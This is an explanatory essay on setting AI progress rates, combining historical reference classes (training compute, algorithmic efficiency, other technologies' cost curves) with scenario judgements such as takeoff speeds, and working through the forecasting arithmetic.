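# Combining historical reference classes with scenario judgements to set AI progress rates

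## What a progress rate is, and why both history and scenarios are used to set it

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach particular abilities and how fast they will improve. Many forecasts start from inputs. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with a given ability, then projects how soon growth in computing power and better algorithms will make that training feasible. The *Direct Approach interactive model* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, works this way. The user enters future growth in training spending, in the computation a dollar buys and in the quality of algorithms. The user also enters how much computation would be needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model then gives a probability of transformative AI for each year.

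Most of those entries are growth rates, which nobody can observe in advance, and the answer depends heavily on them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) illustrates how much. It forecasts the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, where length is the working time a skilled person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and if that trend continues, month-long tasks come within reach in 2029. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028, the date moves to 2033. For month-long tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The model assumes that computing power is all that limits algorithmic research, so halving the growth rate of computing power also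 halves the rate of algorithmic progress. If researchers (human or AI) matter too, and their numbers keep growing, a slowdown in computing power would cause a shorter delay.

### Units

A progress rate is the proportional growth per year of a stated quantity, meaning that the quantity multiplies by some factor each year rather than adding a fixed amount. Forecasters write this rate as a yearly multiple, a doubling time, or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten, often "OOMs") per year. For a yearly multiple *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 / log₂ *g*, and the number of orders of magnitude per year is log₁₀ *g*. For example, something that grows 4× a year doubles every six months and grows by log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6, orders of magnitude a year.

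Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, lists several current rates in all three forms:

| Quantity | Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation that goes into training frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
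| AI chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

The word "stated" in the definition matters because "AI compute" grows 5× a year if it means the largest training runs, but 2.5× a year if it means the output of the chip industry. Percentages are also easy to confuse with multiples. Growth of 49% a year is a multiple of 1.49, while a multiple of 4 is growth of 300%. Small differences in the rate compound, so five years at 4× a year multiplies a quantity by about 1,000, and five years at 5× multiplies it by about 3,100.

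### Effective compute and its parts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when the computation needed halves. Effective compute is the product of the two. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can use the same chips to train a model that would previously have required twice as many, so its effective compute also doubles.

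Logarithms turn products into sums, so growth rates in orders of magnitude simply add:

log (effective compute) = log (training compute) + log (algorithmic efficiency)

Growth in training compute splits the same way. On Epoch's dashboard, the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5× a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude, and chip performance per dollar grows by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Together they give 0.71, close to the 0.70 that Epoch measures directly for training compute, although the periods do not quite match.

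*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies three annual growth rates: 1.5× for the computation a dollar buys, 2.5× for investment in hardware and 3× for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25×, which the report rounds down to 10×, or one order of magnitude a year. Over ten years, that compounds to a factor of ten billion, and without the rounding it would be about three times larger. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli settled on a higher total of about 28× a year, combining 6.3× from software and 4.5× from compute. Software accounts for 55% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The two totals differ almost threefold after one year and more than thirty-thousandfold after ten.

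Algorithmic efficiency is the weakest input in all such calculations. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinionated newsletter post from Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Multiplying that interval by Epoch's 5× a year for training compute gives growth in effective compute of 10× to 250× a year. Over five years, the two ends of that range lead to totals about seven orders of magnitude apart. Data are scarce because developers often keep the computation behind their models secret and because benchmarks saturate before they can show a long trend.

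The algorithm term in the sum also depends on the compute term. The same post describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Part of what analysts record as algorithmic progress may therefore come from running a few good ideas at larger scale. Whitfill and colleagues also link the two terms, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. For either reason, a forecaster who lowers only the compute rate has probably understated the slowdown.

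Effective compute is an input, and it is easily confused with what AI systems can do. Capability measures have their own rates and sometimes a different kind of scale. Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. METR's time horizon has a doubling time because it is measured in minutes, but Epoch's index does not because its points have no natural zero.

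Inputs and capabilities can also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three of four capability measures, the trend for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep as the earlier trend. Over the same years, Epoch fits a single 5× trend to training compute. Several practices changed within a few months, including how much computation models use while answering, which isn't counted in training compute.

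A forecaster needs a conversion factor to get from inputs to capabilities. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, this factor is the percentage gain in time horizon from each extra 1% of training compute. The growth rate of the time horizon equals the factor multiplied by the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms. They checked whether the factor stays constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which size varies but the algorithms stay the same. One slope fitted both families fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some flattening at the top, though they do not consider the test decisive.

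### Outside view, inside view and reference class

Research on planning distinguishes two kinds of estimate that could inform the rate: the outside view, which is based on the record of similar cases, and the inside view, which is based on the workings of the particular case. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

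Those earlier teams formed a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the current one to supply a starting estimate. A larger class can give more than a rough range. It can give a probability distribution, which is a set of possible outcomes with a chance attached to each. For *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a study for the UK transport department, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects collected the schedules of 112 building projects such as stations, museums and office blocks. Half of them overran their planned time by 5% or less, and 80% overran by 68% or less. Going by that class, a new station planned to take 40 months has a 50% chance of opening within 42 months and an 80% chance of opening within 67. The shape of the distribution matters a good deal here, because some projects ran so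 late that the average overrun was 32%, far above the median of 5%.

The outside view has the better record on ordinary projects, and Flyvbjerg argues firmly for it, but planners seldom discard the inside view. Hong Kong's works officials budget for risk by listing what might go wrong on a particular road and adding up the likely costs. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects*, proposed checking these estimates against a class of completed roads. At the earliest planning stage, that class implied adding 26% to the estimated time for a 50% chance of finishing on schedule, and 75% for an 80% chance. They accepted that a planner may adjust the class figure for a particular project, but only on strong evidence, because any adjustment can bring back the planner's optimism. Oxford Global Projects reviewed later studies and concluded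 that combining the two views gives the most accurate forecasts overall.

The outside view is harder to apply to AI than to roads. Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. A forecaster of AI progress might use the past decade of AI, other technologies, or whole economies, and people who agree on the method still disagree about which class to use.

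### What each source lacks

Extrapolating a growth trend assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this as a basic limit of the method in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND. The length of training runs is one example. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, and on current trends developers reach that length around 2027. This limit does not show in the earlier data and has to be inferred from the reasons developers lengthen their runs. If duration stopped growing and nothing replaced it, annual growth in training compute would drop from 5× to about 3.6×. Developers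 could also respond by adding chips faster, in which case the trend might continue.

The growth rates in the table above imply a larger limit of the same sort. Training compute grows 5× a year and the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5×, so the share of that supply used by the largest training runs doubles about every year, which cannot continue for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world total, and that once they hold much of that total, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. A forecaster who only fits lines to past data cannot account for these limits.

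Scenarios can include changes that a historical trend leaves out. A scenario is a described course of events, such as a stall when money or chips run short, or a fast takeoff, in which AI capability rises far faster than its earlier trend. But a scenario can be coherent and detailed and still be improbable. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods". Kahneman's colleagues, for example, had a plausible but mistaken account of how they would finish their curriculum in about two years.

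A scenario alone does not determine a progress rate either. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) describes the period between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Investment would surge, and AI would take over part of AI research. He thinks the effective compute in training runs would probably grow more than 5× a year during that period, and could grow 100× a year. These two figures differ by a factor of twenty, though both come from the same scenario. He anchors his guesses in historical data, which show algorithmic efficiency on an image-recognition benchmark doubling every 10 to 16 months and computation per dollar doubling every two and a half years.

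Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as a way to organise scenarios, and to prepare for those that are plausible and consequential without first agreeing on their probabilities, much as defence planners do. This is sensible advice for contingency planning, but it does not help a forecaster whose model requires a number for next year's growth in algorithmic efficiency.

To fill the box, forecasters who combine the two sources take three steps:

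1. They get rates from records. They choose one or more reference classes, measure the growth per year in each, and keep the spread of results as well as the middle.
2. They get rates from scenarios. For each course of events they work out what would speed progress up or hold it back, and turn that into a range of yearly growth.
3. They weight and merge. Each scenario receives a probability, its scenario weight, and the forecaster averages the separate distributions by those weights into a single one, known as a mixture distribution.

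## Which past records can serve as reference classes

A forecaster estimating next year's growth in algorithmic efficiency first has to choose which past records to use. Next year will be part of the history of language-model research, but also of computer algorithms and of technology in general, and each of these histories gives a different rate. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome differs from class to class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, a name that goes back to Hans Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949).

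Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but he saw that this sometimes fails. A doctor might have good figures for smokers and good figures for people with a rare disease, but hardly any cases of smokers with the disease. The two sets of figures do not determine the rate for people in both groups. AI forecasters are often in a similar position, with long records for ordinary technologies but hardly any for a technology that does part of its own research.

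Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects everyone who uses probabilities, including people who treat them as degrees of belief rather than frequencies. In his view, probabilities are always relative to some condition. If so, there is no single correct "historical rate" for AI, and a forecaster who gives one should say which reference class it comes from.

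The choice of reference class can decide the forecast. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AI will transform society rest largely on different readings of the history of technology. One of their examples is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that any individual technology grows quickly and then levels off, but expects exponential growth to continue because each new technology takes over from the last. Whether a forecaster should expect AI to plateau therefore depends on whether they class it as an individual technology or as a succession of technologies.

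The term "outside view" can hide which method a forecaster is using. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people use it for reference class forecasting, but also for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Good evidence for reference class forecasting then lends credibility to the other methods. He suggested dropping the term and naming the method instead. His complaint applies here because "training compute grows 5× a year" extrapolates a single series, whereas Flyvbjerg's roads were separate, completed projects. The success of reference classes in construction is therefore only weak evidence for trend extrapolation.

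A forecaster can still defend the choice of a class in two ways. The first is to show that past and future growth share the same causes. Training compute grew because developers bought more chips, used better ones and ran them for longer, so past years are informative for as long as those causes continue. The second is to show that the class predicts well, which anyone can check by forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a combined score for AI capabilities. A straight line through the data up to September 2024 gave slightly low forecasts for the following year. Because this was one test at one date, it justifies less trust than hundreds of successful tests would.

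### Training compute

AI's own history is the narrowest class available. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower rate, about 4.1× a year, for the broader class of notable AI models. Over five years, the difference between 4.1× and 5× compounds to a factor of 2.7.

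Data coverage can greatly affect measured growth rates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports that the training compute of the best-scoring model in its data rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Growth of 5× a year would give a factor of about 13 over the 19 months between these models' releases. But GPT-4, which used far more training compute than Llama 2, was already out when Llama 2 appeared, so much of the apparent growth comes from which models are in the dataset.

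The growth rate also depends on which years a forecaster includes. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5× a year only since 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly 6× in 2023. An average over both periods would not match the growth rate in either.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, and estimates of its growth disagree largely because researchers hold different kinds of performance fixed.

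The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fixed the error that a model makes when predicting the next word of standard collections of text, and used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates this error to the number of parameters in the model (*N*) and the amount of training text (*D*):

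error = A / N^α + B / D^β

The estimate assumes that each parameter and each word of text counts for more every year, by a constant percentage. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective text add up to the growth rate of effective compute from algorithms. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7× gain per year.

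This figure covers pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning. It also includes gains from better data as if they came from better algorithms. Developers tended to scale up and improve their methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate with any regression. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, but compounding 2.7× a year would give only about 7,500×, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

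Gundlach and colleagues instead retrained small models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the amounts of compute used in 2023. Their results account for a gain of 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. Most of that gain comes from innovations that help more at larger scale. Without those, the gain is 2.6× over the eleven years, or about 9% a year.

Other researchers fix a score on tests of what finished models can do, so their estimates include improvements made after pre-training. The *Rosetta Stone* paper uses its combined capability score, and Whitfill and colleagues use METR's time horizon. Both calculations rearrange the earlier equation for capability growth, with growth rates in logarithms:

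growth in algorithmic efficiency = (growth in capability / s) − growth in training compute

Here *s* is the conversion factor from compute to capability, which researchers estimate from families of models that share a training recipe. There are few such families, and small errors in *s* have large effects because the equation divides by it. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, *s* is 0.20 for the LLaMA 2 family, which implies that efficiency grows 4× a year, and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which implies 20×. The central estimate is 6×, with a range from 1× to 50×. Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5×.

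Researchers also have to decide whether to track the typical model or the one that reaches a given score with the least compute. Mertens and colleagues did both, using 809 models and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Holding compute and developer constant, they found that algorithms shared across the field improved 7.5× between the first and last periods, or about 3.5× a year measured between the periods' midpoints. But the least compute that any major developer used to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

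*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also tracks the models that reach a given ability with the least training compute, and finds algorithmic progress of 16× to 60× a year from 2023 to 2025. A record-holding small model benefits from all its developer's advantages, and it may have learned from the outputs of a larger model whose training compute isn't counted. These rates are useful for predicting how soon small developers can copy an existing ability, but they are a poor guide to the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

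Even the level at which the score is fixed affects the measured rate of progress. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image classification had fallen. It halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. Their preferred method, a statistical model of the whole dataset, gave a halving time of nine months.

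Finally, some estimates concern the cost of running a model instead of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of this decline comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Limiting the comparison to open models and removing hardware gains leaves a factor of about 3 a year for algorithms.

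The table converts these results into yearly multiples. Intervals are 95% unless it says otherwise.

| Source | What is held fixed | Growth in efficiency per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | Error in predicting text, relative to an older design | 2.1× | none given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that do not depend on scale | The same | 1.09× | none given |
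| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined capability score | 6× | 1× to 50× (full range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, typical model | about 3.5× | none given |
| MIRI | Capability score, cheapest model | 16× to 60× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy in classifying images | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Score on science questions, running cost | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) |

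Many of the central estimates lie between 2× and 4×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three such figures, with halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because they describe different quantities. Text prediction between 2012 and 2023 and the running cost of open models in 2025 could easily have improved at different speeds. It makes more sense to use the estimate that matches the quantity in one's own model than to average them all.

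### Pooling several estimates

Sometimes no row matches well, and a forecaster has to combine several. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software. One input is the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. For this rate, Tadepalli pooled four estimates, each in log points (the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple). The table lists his rates and weights, and the spread that each source's interval implies.

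| Estimate | Log points per year | Weight | Standard deviation of the log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 1.17 | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 0.29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.29 (borrowed from the row above) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.92 | 1/6 | 0.47 |

*The Price of Progress* gets half the weight because only it measures running costs. Tadepalli did not rely on it alone because it draws on a small set of open models over a short period, while the other three cover about a decade and count computation directly. The weighted average of the rates is

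½ × 1.17 + ⅙ × (0.99 + 0.09 + 0.92) = 0.92,

or about 2.5× a year. He averaged the standard deviations in the same way, which gives 0.40, and assumed that the rate has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 2.02 log points, or 1.5× to 7.5× a year.

The 0.09 in this pool comes from an earlier version of the Gundlach experiments. The ICML abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total gain of 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The revision does not affect Tadepalli's input, because the scale-independent part of the gain was 2.6× in both versions.

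A more serious weakness of his method is that averaging the four spreads captures the uncertainty within each source but ignores how far the sources disagree. The estimate of 0.09 lies almost six standard deviations below the pooled centre, so the final distribution gives it practically no chance of being right, even though it carries a sixth of the weight. A mixture distribution, which averages the four distributions themselves with the same weights, would keep the disagreement. It has a median of about 0.96 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.07 to 2.5 log points, or growth of 7% to about 12× a year.

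The wider interval isn't necessarily better, because it gives about a one-in-six chance that running costs improve by only around 9% a year, which is hard to reconcile with the direct measurements. If the 0.09 measures the wrong thing, it is cleaner to drop it, which raises the centre to 1.08 log points, or 2.9× a year. As it stands, the low estimate lowers the centre without widening the range. The sources also overlap, since Ho and colleagues adapted their 2024 method from Erdil and Besiroglu, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. A flaw in that method would affect both estimates.

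### The costs of other technologies

Records of AI progress are short, but forecasters can use longer ones from other technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used cost records for 53 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware, mainly to study how large the errors in trend extrapolation tend to be.

They treated progress as a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the logarithm of the quantity in question. Each year *y* changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with mean zero and variance K². The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. To forecast *t* years ahead, the forecaster adds *t* times this average to the current value of *y*.

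Two things push the forecast off. The next *t* years will bring shocks of their own. The *m* past shocks also distorted the estimate of the drift, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the *t* years. Therefore

forecast error = (sum of *t* future shocks) − (t/m) × (sum of *m* past shocks).

If the shocks are independent, their variances add. The future shocks contribute tK². The past ones contribute (t/m)² × mK², which simplifies to K²t²/m. The total is

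variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m).

Future shocks cause most of the forecast variance at short horizons, but uncertainty about the drift causes most of it once the forecast horizon (t) is longer than the data record (m). A five-year record is therefore a weak basis for a twenty-year forecast, even if the trend in that record looks straight.

The formula can be applied to training compute for frontier language models. There are about six yearly changes since 2020, so m = 6, and the drift is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch's 90% interval of 4× to 6× gives a rough value for K. On a logarithmic scale it extends about 0.09 on either side of its centre, which implies a standard error of about 0.054. Under a random walk the standard error of the drift is K/√m, so K is about 0.13. For a forecast five years ahead,

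variance = 0.13² × (5 + 25/6) ≈ 0.155,

and the standard deviation is about 0.39 orders of magnitude. The central forecast is growth of about 3,100×, with a 90% interval from about 700× to 14,000×. In yearly terms that is 3.7× to 6.7×. A forecaster who simply compounded Epoch's 4× and 6× would get 1,000× to 7,800×, which is too narrow because it leaves out the shocks still to come.

Even 700× to 14,000× is probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks tend to carry over from one year to the next, and their data fit best if about 63% of each year's shock recurs the following year. With the same K, that would widen the interval to about 460× to 21,000×. K is also uncertain when estimated from only a few years of data, and technologies that improved faster tended to be more erratic.

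Farmer and Lafond's class is persuasive because of its predictive record. They made forecasts throughout each series, using five years of data at a time, and compared them with what happened. After they adjusted for how erratic each technology was, the errors from all 53 followed roughly the same distribution. This supports using the formula on a new technology. However, they had kept only technologies with a clear record of improvement, so the class is little help in estimating the chance that progress fails altogether.

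It also provides little evidence about the rate for AI. Most of these costs fell by between a few percent and a few tens of percent a year, while training compute grows 5× a year, partly because developers keep spending more. A forecaster can take the drift from AI's own history and use the other technologies to judge how quickly the error should grow. This works as long as the drift and K stay constant and there is no ceiling. The limit on the length of training runs would break those conditions, and the formula does not account for it.

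### Other algorithms

Other algorithms offer a closer comparison for algorithmic efficiency. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), traced more than a hundred families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. About half had improved little or not at all, but 30% to 43% had improved faster than computer hardware on problems with a million inputs, according to a 2024 review of this research by Ho and colleagues.

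An average over this class would mean little, because many of its members barely improved while a long tail improved rapidly. Language models have clearly been in that tail so far. Starting from the whole class would ignore a decade of evidence about them, but restricting it to fast improvers would assume that language models will keep improving quickly.

Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, shows why that assumption is risky. According to studies that Ho and colleagues summarise, linear programming software became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7× a year, the same rate they found for language models. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made it only nine times faster, or about 12% a year. Speed on old problems understates the later progress, since much of the benefit came from solving problems that had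 been out of reach. But a forecaster in 1995 who extended the earlier rate would have overestimated the later speedup by many orders of magnitude.

### Sudden jumps

Smooth trends can also break upwards. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such breaks in 37 technological trends (Katja Grace, *Discontinuous progress in history: an update*, 2020). The group measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It found ten that clearly exceeded a hundred years, including the first nuclear weapons, which greatly increased explosive power per kilogram, and the discovery in the 1980s of materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures.

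A random walk with bell-curve shocks rules out events like these. In the training-compute example, even ten years of progress in one year would take a shock of 6.3 orders of magnitude, about 48 times K. Someone who takes the AI Impacts cases seriously has to account for jumps separately, either with a distribution with much fatter tails or as a scenario with its own weight.

It is hard to tell from the study how much weight a forecast should give to sudden jumps. The researchers started partly from events that people had suggested as likely examples, so their trends are not a random sample of technologies. Finding ten events in 37 trends shows that such jumps happen, but that rate would be too high to use as a base rate. The study also counts jumps over whole histories, some of them centuries long, while an AI forecaster usually wants the chance of a jump within the next few years.

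## How a qualitative scenario becomes a range of rates

A forecaster who treats a jump or a plateau as a separate scenario still has to give it a growth rate, and scenario names rarely include one. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an *Economist* article that the Hindustan Times reprinted in June 2026, uses "fast take-off" for the idea that self-improving AI would soon become superintelligent. This description doesn't specify what is growing, between which two levels, or over how many months, and a forecaster needs all three to put a rate into a model.

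### Quantity, threshold and period

Early definitions of AI takeoff speed focused on how long the takeoff would last. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, used "fast" to mean weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff from when AI reaches human level to when it far surpasses people. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Neither author gives a unit for the amount of progress made in that time, so readers can't convert these durations into a yearly multiple.

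In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines slow and fast takeoff by the growth of world output, which statisticians already measure. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without the earlier one. Doubling in four years means average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. At today's growth of about 3%, the world economy takes more than two decades to double. The definition's weakness is that AI could become very capable long before it affects economic output.

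Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures capability more directly. It counts how many years AI takes to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find automation profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI. Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

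Whether an AI takeoff counts as fast depends on the definition. Suppose AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in three years and becomes superintelligent eight months later. Firms adopt it so slowly, however, that world output barely accelerates until the end, when it doubles within a year. Bostrom would call this takeoff moderate, while Christiano would call it fast. Davidson would report its length as three years, which is his median estimate.

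A few scenarios come with a rate. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), describes human-level AI systems that take over AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithmic efficiency would grow by at least 100,000× a year, compared with about 3× a year over an ordinary decade. The scenario has a quantity, a threshold and a period, so a forecaster can put it into a model and argue about whether it is likely.

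### What a historical analogue can supply

One way to give a scenario a rate is to find a technology that once progressed as the scenario describes. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organisation, paired each of its four scenarios for AI in 2030 with such a technology, and it considers all four scenarios plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises the scenarios.

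| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft speed, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can handle longer tasks but struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after a run of breakthroughs from the 1940s to the 1960s |
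| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month | Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

These analogues are a better guide to the shape of a curve than to its slope. For example, Moore's law, a doubling every two years, is growth of only 1.41× a year, while training compute now grows 5× a year. A forecaster who applied the Moore's law rate to training compute would turn "progress continues" into a severe slowdown.

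The rate also depends on the quantity chosen. Airliners stopped getting faster after 1960, but later models burned less fuel per passenger. Similarly, AI benchmark scores could level off while the cost of reaching them kept falling. The history of antibiotics is even harder to translate into a rate of AI progress, because a count of new drugs per decade has no obvious counterpart in training compute or algorithmic efficiency.

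Even a well-measured analogue can contain several rates of progress. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007, under $8,000 in late 2011 and about $700 in 2020. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year until late 2007, 5.5 a year from then until late 2011, and 1.3 a year from then until 2020. The fastest decline lasted about four years, so data ending in 2011 would show an acceleration that did not continue.

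Borrowing the change in slope is more defensible than borrowing the slope itself. On a logarithmic scale, the decline in sequencing costs became about four times as steep after 2007. If algorithmic efficiency now grows 3× a year and its slope also quadrupled, it would grow 3⁴, or 81×, a year. The same method gives 3× a year if progress continues at its current pace and 1× (no growth) if it stalls. This produces a range of rates, but each rests on a single case that someone chose because it fitted the scenario.

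The OECD's scenarios for 2030 can give a firmer rate when they include something measurable. In "Progress continues", AI completes tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Bengio and colleagues put METR's time horizon in 2025 at 2.5 hours for 50% success and 20 to 30 minutes for 80% success. To reach a month by 2030, the 50% horizon would have to double about every ten months and the 80% horizon about every seven. The scenario therefore continues the historical seven-month trend if the required success rate is 80%, but is slower than that trend if it is 50%.

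Scenarios tied to specific dates also become outdated. The OECD's stall scenario begins after 2025, but in 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks with 80% success, a figure cited by the futurist Ramez Naam. Three hours is six to nine times the 2025 level. Forecasters who include a stall now have to start it from the higher level.

### Distance divided by speed

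The alternative to using an analogue is to model what would drive the change. Davidson does this by estimating how far AI has to go and how quickly it would get there. He measures the distance as the extra effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, compared with AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

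The evidence for that distance is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. A comparison of brain size with IQ suggests about two. The true distance could lie anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude, so in a three-year takeoff effective compute could grow by as little as 2× a year or by more than 400× a year.

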